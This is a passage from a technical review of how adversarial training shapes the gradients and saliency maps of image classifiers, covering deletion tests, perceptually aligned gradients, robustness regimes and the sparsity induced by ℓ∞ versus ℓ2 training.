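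A two-dimensional example shows why ordinary training would tilt a boundary and adversarial training would straighten it. Two classes of points are centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. The centres are much further apart horizontally, but the vertical coordinate predicts the class better, because each centre is ten standard deviations from zero vertically and only 3.3 horizontally.

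The most accurate linear classifier weights each coordinate by the difference between the class centres divided by the variance. The weights are 2/0.09 ≈ 22 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000 for the vertical one, so the gradient points almost straight up. A perturbation of 0.12 against the gradient moves the point (1, 0.1) to roughly (1, −0.02), where points of either class are extremely rare.

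An adversary with an ℓ2 budget larger than 0.1 can cancel the vertical difference, so relying on it no longer helps the classifier. The table shows how the best linear classifier changes.

| ℓ2 budget | Horizontal weight for each unit of vertical weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 |

As the budget grows, the weights approach the ratio of 10 to 1 at which the gradient lies along the line between the two centres. A perturbation in that direction turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Kim and colleagues describe the two classes as mirroring each other across the boundary.

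Their own check, also two-dimensional, used three small ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to separate two normally distributed classes of 3,000 points each. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. The ordinary network's boundary was tilted along the low-variance direction, so adversarial perturbations moved points away from the data. Adversarial training removed the tilt, more fully with the larger budget, and perturbations then moved points towards the other class. The appendix mistakenly gives both classes the same mean and a covariance matrix that no distribution can have, so the published code is a better starting point for repeating the check.

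The check shows that adversarial training can straighten a boundary when the data contain a suitable low-variance direction. Kim and colleagues did not measure the tilt of an image network's boundary and left a fuller test to later work. Zhang and Zhu's frequency experiment offers some indirect support. Their robust network did far better than the standard one on images reduced to their coarse layout, as one would expect if the standard network relied on fine, low-variance detail.

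More recent evidence suggests that the correction is far from complete. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the directions in which natural images vary most with those in which a model's "perceptual manifold" varies most. This manifold is roughly the set of inputs that the model assigns to a class. For standard models, the two sets of directions matched no better than chance. The match improved with robustness, but even in the most robust models it was only slightly better than chance. Because the measurement covers every input the model assigns to the class, including those that look nothing like photographs, a robust model's gradient at a real photograph could still follow the manifold of natural images. But the result is evidence against the stronger idea that robust models have learned that manifold as a whole.

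### Deleting pixels and retraining

A gradient that points towards realistic images may still give a poor account of what the network uses. Kim and colleagues knew of the case of guided backpropagation, whose sharp maps mostly recover the image, and so they added two tests of the ranking of pixels. Both come from Hooker and colleagues. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest, while keep-and-retrain (KAR) deletes those it ranks lowest. For each classifier, the procedure on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

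1. Compute the map for every image and rank the pixels.
2. Replace a fraction of the pixels with a constant value: the highest-ranked for ROAR, the lowest-ranked for KAR. The fractions were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
3. Train three new networks on the altered images at each fraction, and average their test accuracy.
4. Do the same with randomly ranked pixels.
5. Plot accuracy against the fraction deleted, and take the area between the curve for the map and the curve for random deletion.

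A network that has never seen blanked-out pixels may fail on them just because they are unfamiliar. Retraining the network on the altered images lets it adapt to them, so low accuracy after retraining suggests that the deleted pixels carried information that the rest of the image lacks.

Suppose that with half the pixels deleted, a new network is 60 per cent accurate if the deleted pixels were chosen at random, 45 per cent if they were the top-ranked ones, and 68 per cent if they were the lowest-ranked ones. The map then scores 15 percentage points under ROAR (60 − 45) and 8 points under KAR (68 − 60). A score of zero means that the map ranks pixels no better than chance.

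The tests measure what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original classifier used. If every picture contained two identical copies of the object and the classifier used only the left one, a faithful map would mark the left copy. Deleting that copy would barely reduce a new network's accuracy, because the right copy would remain, so the faithful map would get a low ROAR score.

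The positions of the deleted pixels can also reveal the class. If a robust network's map traces the outline of a horse, keeping only the marked pixels leaves a horse-shaped pattern that a new network could recognise whatever the pixels' colours. This would raise the map's KAR score but count against it under ROAR, where the blanked-out pixels would still show the outline. Because the loss gradient depends on the correct label, the choice of deleted pixels may also carry information about the label that was not visible in the image.

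### Scores, norms and accuracy

Kim and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08. For ℓ∞, the appendix gives a range of 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002. That would mean 200 budgets instead of 20, so the upper limit was probably 0.04, or about 5/255 on the scale from 0 to 1. They tested the plain loss gradient and gradient-times-input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. With two kinds of map, two tests, five fractions and three repetitions, they retrained 60 networks for each classifier.

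Kim and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between the scores and the perturbation budget used in training, under both tests, for both norms and for both kinds of map. The one exception was the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks, which did not follow the trend under KAR. They conclude that adversarial training makes the gradient a better reflection of what the network has learned. Given the limits of the tests, a safer conclusion is that the rankings became better at finding pixels that carry information about the class.

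Kim and colleagues relate the exception to how the maps look. Gradients from ℓ2-trained networks are smooth, while those from ℓ∞-trained networks are sparser and more broken up. At a given accuracy, ℓ2 training scored slightly better on ROAR, and ℓ∞ training scored much better on KAR. They infer that maps from ℓ2-trained networks are better at picking out important pixels, and maps from ℓ∞-trained networks at picking out unimportant ones.

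Redundancy between neighbouring pixels may be part of the reason. When KAR uses a smooth map to delete 90 per cent of the pixels, the remaining 10 per cent tend to lie in a few solid patches, where adjacent pixels have nearly the same colour. Random deletion leaves pixels scattered over the whole picture, which form a coarse version of it. A smooth map can therefore rank individual pixels sensibly and still score little or no better than a random ranking.

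Gradient-times-input scored higher than the plain gradient, as one would expect in tests that delete pixels. For a linear function, setting a pixel with value x and derivative g to zero changes the output by −xg, so gradient-times-input gives the exact size of the effect. For example, deleting a pixel with value 0.9 and derivative 1 lowers the output by 0.9, while deleting one with value 0.1 and derivative 2 lowers it by 0.2. Gradient-times-input ranks the first pixel higher, but the plain gradient ranks the second higher because it measures the effect of a small change rather than a deletion. The higher score shows that gradient-times-input suits deletion tests, but it may not be better for other purposes.

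As the scores rose, accuracy on ordinary images fell nearly monotonically under both tests, again except for the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR. Kim and colleagues therefore did not think adversarial training could replace more elaborate attribution methods. They suggested combining it with methods such as integrated gradients, or finding better ways to apply ℓ∞ training.

The perturbation budget affects both the gradients and the accuracy, so the experiment does not show that better gradients cause the loss of accuracy. Another way of improving the gradients might reduce accuracy less. The classifier was also a small convolutional network that reached only 73.6 per cent accuracy with ordinary training, and a larger one may lose less accuracy for the same robustness.

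The scores must peak at some intermediate budget. With a large enough budget, an adversary can turn any image into any other, so the best a network can do is give the same output for every image. Its gradient is then zero everywhere, the ranking of pixels is arbitrary, and the scores return to zero.

### Clear gradients from small budgets

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with small ℓ∞ budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255, and measured its accuracy under a ten-step attack.

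| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures that Aggarwal and colleagues show, the gradients follow the object at all of these budgets, while the standard network's gradients look noisy. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 or 2/255 did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. For all the adversarially trained networks, large perturbations of up to 32/255 also turned images into recognisable members of other classes, such as a frog into a deer. The trade-off Kim and colleagues found can therefore be close to zero at small budgets, at least when the gradients are judged by eye. Aggarwal and colleagues did not measure how closely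 the gradients resemble the object, or test them by deleting pixels.

They describe the low-budget networks as not very robust, which is true under the attack of 8/255. But the network with a budget of 1/255 still classified a third of the images correctly under an attack four times its budget, while the standard network got almost none right. The clear gradients therefore came with modest robustness.

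Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, conversely tested whether training a network to have aligned gradients makes it robust. They trained networks on clean images only and rewarded gradients for pointing in a suitable direction, such as towards the average image of the target class or in one supplied by an image generator. These networks became substantially more robust, and those with better aligned gradients tended to be more robust. The reward used cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length, but the gradients may have become shorter anyway, as with the edge-trained network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

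Many classifiers may fit the data equally well, and even a tiny penalty on the gradient's length favours the ones with short gradients. This helps to explain why a small budget can have a large effect. The size of the penalty matters only when shortening the gradient makes the predictions worse. Lunk and colleagues supported this explanation for networks with one hidden layer by proving that the preference for short gradients remains in the limit as the budget shrinks to zero.

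Lunk and colleagues also ran a sweep of ℓ∞ budgets in 2026, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per budget. Networks trained with small budgets were about as accurate as standard ones on clean images, but their gradients were sparser and had a much lower ℓ1 norm. Existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet showed the same pattern. These measurements agree with Aggarwal and colleagues' pictures. The sweep confirms that small budgets change the gradient, but it does not establish how useful the change is, because a small or sparse gradient is not necessarily recognisable or faithful.

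To test how useful the networks themselves were on images from a different source, Aggarwal and colleagues trained them to read digits in street photographs (SVHN), then tested them on handwritten digits (MNIST) without further training. They also trained a comparison series of networks with increasing amounts of random noise, numbered to match the adversarial budgets.

| Training budget or noise level | SVHN accuracy, adversarial | MNIST accuracy, adversarial | MNIST accuracy, noise |
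|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.72% | 53.98% | 53.98% |
| 1 | 95.40% | 75.99% | 74.65% |
| 2 | 94.73% | 75.73% | 72.14% |
| 4 | 93.31% | 77.26% | 74.30% |
| 8 | 90.02% | 69.25% | 58.20% |

The smallest budget produced nearly all of the gain, and the largest lost part of it. The pattern was stronger in networks trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Their accuracy rose from 75.14 per cent with ordinary training to 82.41 with a budget of 0.1, then fell to 73.99 with a budget of 0.3. Random noise helped nearly as much as small adversarial budgets in both tasks, so the benefit comes from mild robustness in general rather than adversarial training in particular.

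Their last task is closer to saliency maps. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify bird species in photographs, without showing it any bounding boxes, and then used a heatmap from the network to draw a box around the bird. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was above 0.5.

| Training budget | Correct species | Correct box | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 60.37% | 50.00% |
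| 0.5 | 78.69% | 77.93% | 61.03% |
| 1 | 75.88% | 74.55% | 55.89% |
| 2 | 70.02% | 69.93% | 50.10% |

All three robust networks located the bird better than the standard one, and the one with the smallest budget did best on every measure. With a budget of 2, lower accuracy in naming the species cancelled the gain in locating the bird. A correct box requires only that the heatmap cover roughly the right area, so it does not show which parts of the bird the network used to classify it. The test would also penalise a network that recognised a seabird by the surrounding water, even if its heatmap showed this accurately.

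These results need not conflict with the rising scores that Kim and colleagues reported. If their ℓ∞ series did end at about 5/255, it stopped short of 8/255, the budget at which transfer from SVHN to MNIST got worse. The two studies also measure different things, which may have different best budgets.

### When the budget is too large

Srinivas and colleagues give the clearest evidence of a peak in the gradients themselves. They had found that robust training first makes a network less sensitive to changes off the data manifold, and only later to changes along it. They divide this progression into three regimes:

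| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient's resemblance to an image generator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high but falling | roughly constant | high | low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | lower than along the manifold | roughly constant | high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | falls sharply | falling |

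To measure the two kinds of sensitivity on CIFAR-10, they used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold's direction at each image. Like the VAE-GAN of Kim and colleagues, the autoencoder compresses each image to 128 numbers. They drew a random perturbation and split it into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Then they applied perturbations of each kind at a fixed size and recorded how much the network's output changed.

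The diffusion model with which they compared the gradients works by removing noise. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image x at noise level σ, the direction that makes the image more typical is

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

For a pixel with value 0.6 that the model would denoise to 0.5 at σ = 0.5, this gives −0.1/0.25 = −0.4, meaning a darker pixel would be more typical. Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS to score how closely this map resembles the classifier's gradient. LPIPS compares how AlexNet, an older image network, responds to two pictures, and it matches people's judgements of similarity well.

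The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18s, trained with ten random seeds for each setting. The three regimes appeared with ℓ2 adversarial training, a gradient penalty and training on noisy images, so they do not depend on one method. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the resemblance also rose and then fell as the adversarial budget grew. On full-sized ImageNet it only rose, but Srinivas and colleagues used existing robust networks for that test and did not train any excessively robust ones.

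The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible given full knowledge of how the images in each class are distributed. This classifier need not respond to changes that lead away from all real images, but it must respond to changes that turn a cat into a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore propose that training should not make a network more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and they criticise standard benchmarks for rewarding robustness to both kinds of change alike.

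Their main theorem describes the transition from weak to Bayes-aligned robustness. It equates the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length with the share of the output's response to tiny random noise that comes from the noise's off-manifold part. For a gradient of (3, 4) and a manifold along the first coordinate, both shares are 16/25, or 64 per cent. The equality follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, so it does not explain why robust training should lower the share. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this account to justify using robust networks, and describes their gradients as forced to lie close to the manifold. The theorem supports this only for networks that are already much less sensitive off the manifold, and the evidence that robust training produces such networks is experimental.

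The theorem also does not predict the decline under excessive robustness. If training shortens the gradient further, from (3, 0) to (1, 0), it still lies along the manifold, and the saliency map looks the same after rescaling. The map can get worse only if training removes some features along the manifold and keeps others. This is plausible because a growing budget lets the adversary erase weaker features first, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature and many weak ones. The sharp fall in accuracy at the same point supports this explanation.

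The choice of gradient weakens the measurement somewhat. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the result with the diffusion model. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to logit gradients applies here too, because adding the same function to every logit would change this sum by ten times the function's gradient without affecting any decision. Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern with the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone, but the objection also applies to that gradient. It does not apply to the loss gradient, which Kim and colleagues used.

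Kim and colleagues did not report a budget at which their deletion scores began to fall, and Srinivas and colleagues did not delete any pixels. Their experiments therefore do not show whether the budget that gives the most recognisable gradients also gives the best ranking of pixels.

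## How the norm changes the gradient: sparsity under ℓ∞ training, 2020 to 2026

Adversarial training acts roughly as a penalty on the gradient's dual norm, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations and the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) for ℓ2 perturbations. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have Euclidean length 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.4, so ℓ∞ training penalises the second more while ℓ2 training penalises both equally. This suggests that ℓ∞ training should produce sparse maps, in which a few pixels account for most of the gradient's total magnitude. Kim and colleagues noticed in 2019 that maps from ℓ∞-trained networks look sparser than those from ℓ2-trained ones. Later researchers measured the difference and tried to prove it.

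### Why an ℓ1 penalty favours few pixels

The two penalties differ in how strongly they discourage small derivatives. In the gradient (1, 0.1), setting the second derivative to zero lowers the ℓ1 norm from 1.1 to 1, but the ℓ2 norm only from 1.005 to 1. Removing a small derivative next to a large one therefore barely reduces an ℓ2 penalty. An ℓ1 penalty falls by the same amount for each unit removed from the magnitude of any derivative, large or small.

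An ℓ1 penalty concentrates the gradient on the strongest features, but it doesn't determine how the gradient is divided among equally strong ones. When a linear classifier without a constant term has to give the image (3, 4) a score of 25, the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm are a copy of the image, while those with the smallest ℓ1 norm are (0, 6.25), which use only the brighter pixel. If the image is (4, 4) and the score has to be 32, the weights (4, 4) and (8, 0) both have the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, which is 8.

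The lasso is linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, and ridge regression uses a squared ℓ2 penalty instead. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) showed that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives sparse weights much as the lasso does, while ℓ2 adversarial training resembles ridge regression. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues studied models with more weights than data points, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Adversarial training with any perturbation budget below a certain threshold then gives the same solution, the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

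For example, if the only training image is (3, 4) and its target is 25, the best weights are (0, 6.25) for every ℓ∞ budget below 4. Above 4, the adversary can set both pixels to zero, and the best weights are zero.

### The Gini index and the first measurements

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018; published at ICML 2020) asked in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* whether ℓ∞ training also makes classifiers' attributions sparse. Their theory covers single-layer networks, such as logistic regression. They found the final weights too hard to analyse, so they studied the average change in the weights from one training step.

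They shift each feature so that its average is a in one class (y = 1) and −a in the other (y = −1), and call a the feature's strength. Suppose that within each class the feature is independent of the others, and that its current weight w is not zero. Then one step of adversarial training with budget ε changes the size of the weight, on average, by at most

g′ · (a · sign(w) − ε)

where g′ is the average slope of the loss and is never negative. A feature weaker than ε loses weight, and the further its strength falls below ε, the faster it does so. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with a budget of 0.06, the bound is −0.03g′ for each weak feature, whose strength is 0.03, and +0.34g′ for the strong one, whose strength is 0.4. In ordinary training ε is zero, so the bound for the weak features is positive and nothing forces them to shrink.

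A weight of exactly zero behaves differently, because an average step moves it away from zero by g′a. If the feature is weak, the next steps push the weight back, so it ends up close to zero but not necessarily at zero.

Chalasani and colleagues measured integrated gradients and DeepSHAP attributions rather than plain gradients. DeepSHAP uses ideas from game theory to estimate each feature's share of a prediction. In a single-layer network, a feature's integrated gradient is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so sparse weights give sparse attributions.

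They also proved that, for these networks, ℓ∞ adversarial training is exactly equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable attributions. The penalty is the largest possible sum of absolute integrated gradients of the loss between an image and any permitted perturbation of it. The two are equivalent because integrated gradients divide the change in loss among the pixels. Under the worst perturbation every pixel's share is positive, so the shares add up to the rise in loss that adversarial training already includes.

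To measure sparsity, Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. They take the absolute values of the map, sort them from the smallest, v₍₁₎, to the largest, v₍d₎, and compute

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎ / ‖v‖₁) · (d − k + 0.5) / d

The Gini index is 0 for four equal values, 0.31 for the values 1, 1, 2 and 4, and almost 1 for a single bright pixel among thousands. Multiplying every value by ten or shuffling the pixels does not change it. Pure noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero has an index of about 0.41.

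The table shows how much the average Gini index of the integrated gradients rose and how much accuracy fell, compared with an ordinary network. Mushroom and Spambase are tabular datasets, and their models are logistic regressions. The last two columns are for networks trained on clean data with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 on weights | Accuracy lost |
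|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

In the logistic regressions, sparse weights and adversarial training worked about equally well at making the gradient sparse, as expected, because a linear model's weights are its gradient. In the deep networks, sparse weights were much less effective. One reason is that a convolutional layer applies each filter at every position, so even a filter with a single nonzero weight passes a derivative to every pixel.

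These gains probably understate what happens to the plain gradient. With a black baseline, integrated gradients are zero on black pixels in any network, so a standard network's map is already fairly sparse. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both kinds of map on the same networks:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Plain gradient, standard | Plain gradient, robust | Integrated gradients, standard | Integrated gradients, robust |
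|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 1/255 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the gain for integrated gradients is 0.06, the same as Chalasani and colleagues found with that budget, but the gain for the plain gradient is 0.20. The gradients of the standard networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, are only a little sparser than random noise. The gain on ImageNette was small, but so was the budget. The budget of 0.1 used for CIFAR-10 is about three times the usual 8/255.

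### Adversarial training as a total-variation penalty

The theorem of Chalasani and colleagues applies to networks whose gradient points in the same direction at every image. Lunk and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where the direction can change from image to image. They asked which network the training problem selects when several are equally accurate on the data, rather than following the training steps.

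They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a network with one output f(x) that should be near the label. For an image of class 0, an adversary wants to raise f, and for an image of class 1 to lower it. Lunk and colleagues measure how far the adversary can get within the budget, divide by ε, and average over the data. They call this average the nonlocal total variation, TV_ε, and study the objective

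average loss + ε · TV_ε(f)

Suppose f is 0.2 at an image of class 0 and reaches at most 0.5 within a budget of 0.1. If the loss is the difference between output and label, the ordinary loss is 0.2 and the adversarial loss is 0.5. The image contributes (0.5 − 0.2)/0.1 = 3 to TV_ε, and adding 0.1 × 3 to the ordinary loss gives the adversarial loss of 0.5. For this loss, and outputs between 0 and 1, the objective is therefore equivalent to adversarial training.

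As ε shrinks, TV_ε approaches the dual norm of the gradient of f, averaged over the data. For a classifier that jumps sharply from 0 to 1, the total variation measures the size of the decision boundary, giving more weight to the parts where data are dense.

Lunk and colleagues add weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, with strength λ. In their theorem, the number of training images n and the number of hidden units grow while the budget ε and λ shrink to zero, provided ε does not shrink too fast. For example, the network can have as many hidden units as there are images, with ε and λ both set to n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for a thousand images and 0.01 for a million. The trained networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier that has the lowest achievable loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises the average dual norm of the gradient plus α times a measure of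 complexity. Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and the complexity of a function is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an arbitrarily wide network can represent it.

The proof subtracts the lowest achievable loss from the objective and divides the rest by ε. As ε shrinks, the penalty for any fixed amount of avoidable loss grows without bound, which rules out all but the most accurate classifiers. The total variation and the complexity don't grow in this way, so they determine which of the remaining classifiers is optimal. For a linear classifier with weights w, the quantity to minimize is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which resembles the elastic net, a well-known sparse method in statistics.

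Because the penalty is an average over images, a network can lower it by having a gradient of zero at many images or a sparse gradient at each one. Lunk and colleagues expect zero gradients far from the decision boundary and sparse ones near it. The theorem does not give the sparsity of the map for any particular image.

### The theorem's limits

Several of the conditions differ greatly from how people train image classifiers. The budget must shrink to zero, there can be only two classes, and weight decay must stay in a fixed ratio to the budget. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to more classes and to deep residual networks, but have not proved it.

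With cross-entropy loss, the objective is also only a variant of the one used in ordinary adversarial training. If an adversary can lower the score of a class-1 image from 10 to 8, the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training rises only from 0.00005 to 0.0003, while the total variation includes the full drop of 2. The variant therefore penalises the gradient much more on confidently classified images. Lunk and colleagues nevertheless got similar results from the two objectives in experiments with cross-entropy.

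The theory of Lunk and colleagues also requires the data to have a positive density throughout the region of input space under study. This condition fails if photographs lie on a thin surface in that space, as Srinivas and colleagues assume in their account of why robust gradients look meaningful. The two theories therefore explain different things, because Srinivas and colleagues ask why training removes the part of the gradient that leads away from real images, and no such part exists under Lunk and colleagues' condition.

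The ℓ1 penalty may also explain less than it seems to. Lunk and colleagues illustrate the theorem with points in a plane. Both classes are equally likely throughout a central unit square, so the data do not determine where the decision boundary should run there. Ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary through the square. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations produced a much shorter boundary that was partly parallel to the axes, so the gradient on those parts has only one nonzero component. With ℓ2 perturbations, the boundary ran roughly along the diagonal.

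The penalty predicts the ℓ2 result. The data outside the square force the boundary to connect two opposite corners, and the shortest connection is the diagonal, with a length of 1.41. Under the ℓ1 penalty, each stretch of boundary is penalised by its horizontal extent plus its vertical extent. If the points are spread evenly, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 for both the diagonal and a path along two sides of the square. The penalty does not favour either one, just as it did not favour any particular weights for the image (4, 4), so something else in the training must have produced the axis-parallel boundary. Exact ties are less of a concern in real images, because some pixels are much more informative than others.

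### Small gradients and sparse gradients

Lunk and colleagues tested how far the prediction holds in deep networks, using their sweep of ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, with weight decay held constant, and the ImageNet ResNet-50 networks that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. In the sweep, even small budgets had lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and the results were almost identical across all random seeds.

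Their first measure of sparsity is the share of derivatives with an absolute value below a fixed threshold. This share also rose with adversarial training, but it can rise even when the relative sizes of the derivatives stay the same. If four derivatives are all 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, none is below it. Dividing all four by ten puts them all below the threshold, so the measured sparsity jumps from 0 to 100 per cent, although the map is as even as before. Adversarial training does shrink gradients this much. In the Swin networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the average ℓ1 norm fell by a factor of about a hundred. A histogram of derivatives, which Lunk and colleagues show for a ResNet-50 with a budget of 1/255, has the same weakness. It does show that the gradients are not strictly sparse, since very few derivatives are exactly zero.

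Hoyer sparsity avoids the problem by comparing two norms of the same gradient g, which has d components:

Hoyer sparsity = (√d − ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Dividing g by ten divides both norms by ten, so their ratio stays the same. The measure is 1 if only one component is nonzero and 0 if all have the same size. Of the two gradients at the start, (1, 0) scores 1 and (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.03.

Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so the maps become more concentrated, not just fainter. Two further series on CIFAR-10 suggest that the norm is the cause. In networks with ordinary training, more weight decay had very little effect on Hoyer sparsity. Training with ℓ2 perturbations made networks more robust and lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as the budget grew. A lower ℓ1 norm is therefore not in itself a sign of sparsity,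 because shrinking a gradient evenly also lowers its ℓ1 norm.

The effect was modest in the networks that most closely match the theorem's setting. Lunk and colleagues trained these networks, which had one hidden layer of 4,096 units, to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 15/255. The gradient's Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 with ordinary training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. A vector of the same size with normally distributed random components scores about 0.2. Ordinary training therefore spread the gradient more evenly than random noise, and adversarial training increased its sparsity only to about the level of noise, so it was still far from sparse.

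The theorem describes the limit of vanishing budgets, where the gradient norm only breaks ties between equally accurate classifiers. At a larger budget, training can also give up some accuracy for a smaller norm. Suppose classifier A has an avoidable loss of 0.01 and a total variation of 1, while B has no avoidable loss and a total variation of 5. With ε = 0.001, adding ε times the total variation to the avoidable loss gives 0.011 for A and 0.005 for B, so training selects B. With ε = 0.01, the totals are 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, so training selects A. If the classifiers with smaller norms also have sparser gradients, sparsity will rise with the budget as accuracy falls.

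The fixed weight decay has an effect in the same direction. The theorem keeps λ/ε constant, but the CIFAR-10 series fixed λ and varied ε, so the complexity term counted for more relative to the gradient norm at smaller budgets. At ε = 0 only weight decay is left, and weight decay alone did not make the gradients sparse.

Both explanations are compatible with the measurements, but under neither does the series test the theorem, because that would require shrinking the budget and weight decay together as the data grow. Lunk and colleagues did this only for the points in a plane, with 100 to 10,000 training points. The regularised networks approached the best possible accuracy of 80 per cent, and the sum of total variation and weighted complexity was orders of magnitude smaller than with ordinary training.

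They also drew maps for classes that were not in the picture, computing the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" logits for a photograph of a hummingbird. The standard ResNet-50 produced noise, while the robust ones again produced sparser and more structured maps. A clean map for a class therefore doesn't indicate that the network detected evidence for it. Part of the structure may come from a function that all the logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that such a function has no effect on the network's decisions. One photograph can't settle this, but comparing the maps for different classes over many photographs, as Nie and colleagues did for guided backpropagation, would show how much they have in common.

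### Clear maps without sparsity

Networks trained with the ℓ2 norm also have recognisable gradients, so sparsity does not explain why robust gradients are recognisable. The first pictures by Tsipras and colleagues included both ℓ∞- and ℓ2-trained networks, and the gradients of both followed the objects. Etmann and colleagues obtained their rising alignment scores with a penalty on the squared Euclidean length of the gradient. In their review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that recognisable gradients seem to be a general property of robust models, however they were made robust.

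*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes how gradients can be interpretable without being sparse. For a linear classifier separating two normally distributed classes, ℓ2 adversarial training straightens a tilted boundary, as Kim and colleagues also described, which turns the gradient towards the line between the class means. In MNIST, for example, the difference between the average 5 and the average 7 is a smooth image with many nonzero pixels, in which a person can recognise parts of both digits.

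Sparsity is also a different property from recognisability, because neither the Gini index nor Hoyer sparsity depends on where the bright pixels are. Sparsity can make an outline easier to see by darkening the rest of the picture, but it cannot explain why the bright pixels lie next to each other along a bird's edge.

### Choosing the norm to shape the map

A penalty that depends on pixel position could reward connected maps directly. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) start with such a penalty on the gradient and derive the kind of adversary that produces it.

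Instead of a fixed budget, they charge the adversary a cost h(δ) for each perturbation δ. If g is the gradient of the loss, the adversary's best net gain is approximately

h*(g) = max over δ of [ g·δ − h(δ) ]

In convex analysis this function is the Fenchel conjugate of h, written h*. A fixed ℓ∞ budget is the special case in which h is zero for perturbations within the budget and infinite for all others, and the conjugate is then ε‖g‖₁. Taking the conjugate of a convex penalty twice gives back the original function. So Gong and colleagues can choose the gradient penalty h* they want and take its conjugate to find h, the penalty on the adversary's perturbations.

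To get connected maps, they divide the image into patches and penalise the group norm, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the gradient in each patch. For example, an image of four pixels in two patches could have the gradient (3, 4 | 0, 0) or (3, 0 | 4, 0), where the bar separates the patches. Both have an ℓ1 norm of 7 and a Euclidean length of 5, but the group norm is 5 for the first and 3 + 4 = 7 for the second, so the penalty favours keeping the nonzero derivatives in the same patch. The matching adversary may change each patch by a Euclidean length of up to ε. The penalty does not depend on how pixels are arranged within a patch or how patches are arranged within the image, so it can favour blobs over scattered dots, but not an outline over a blob.

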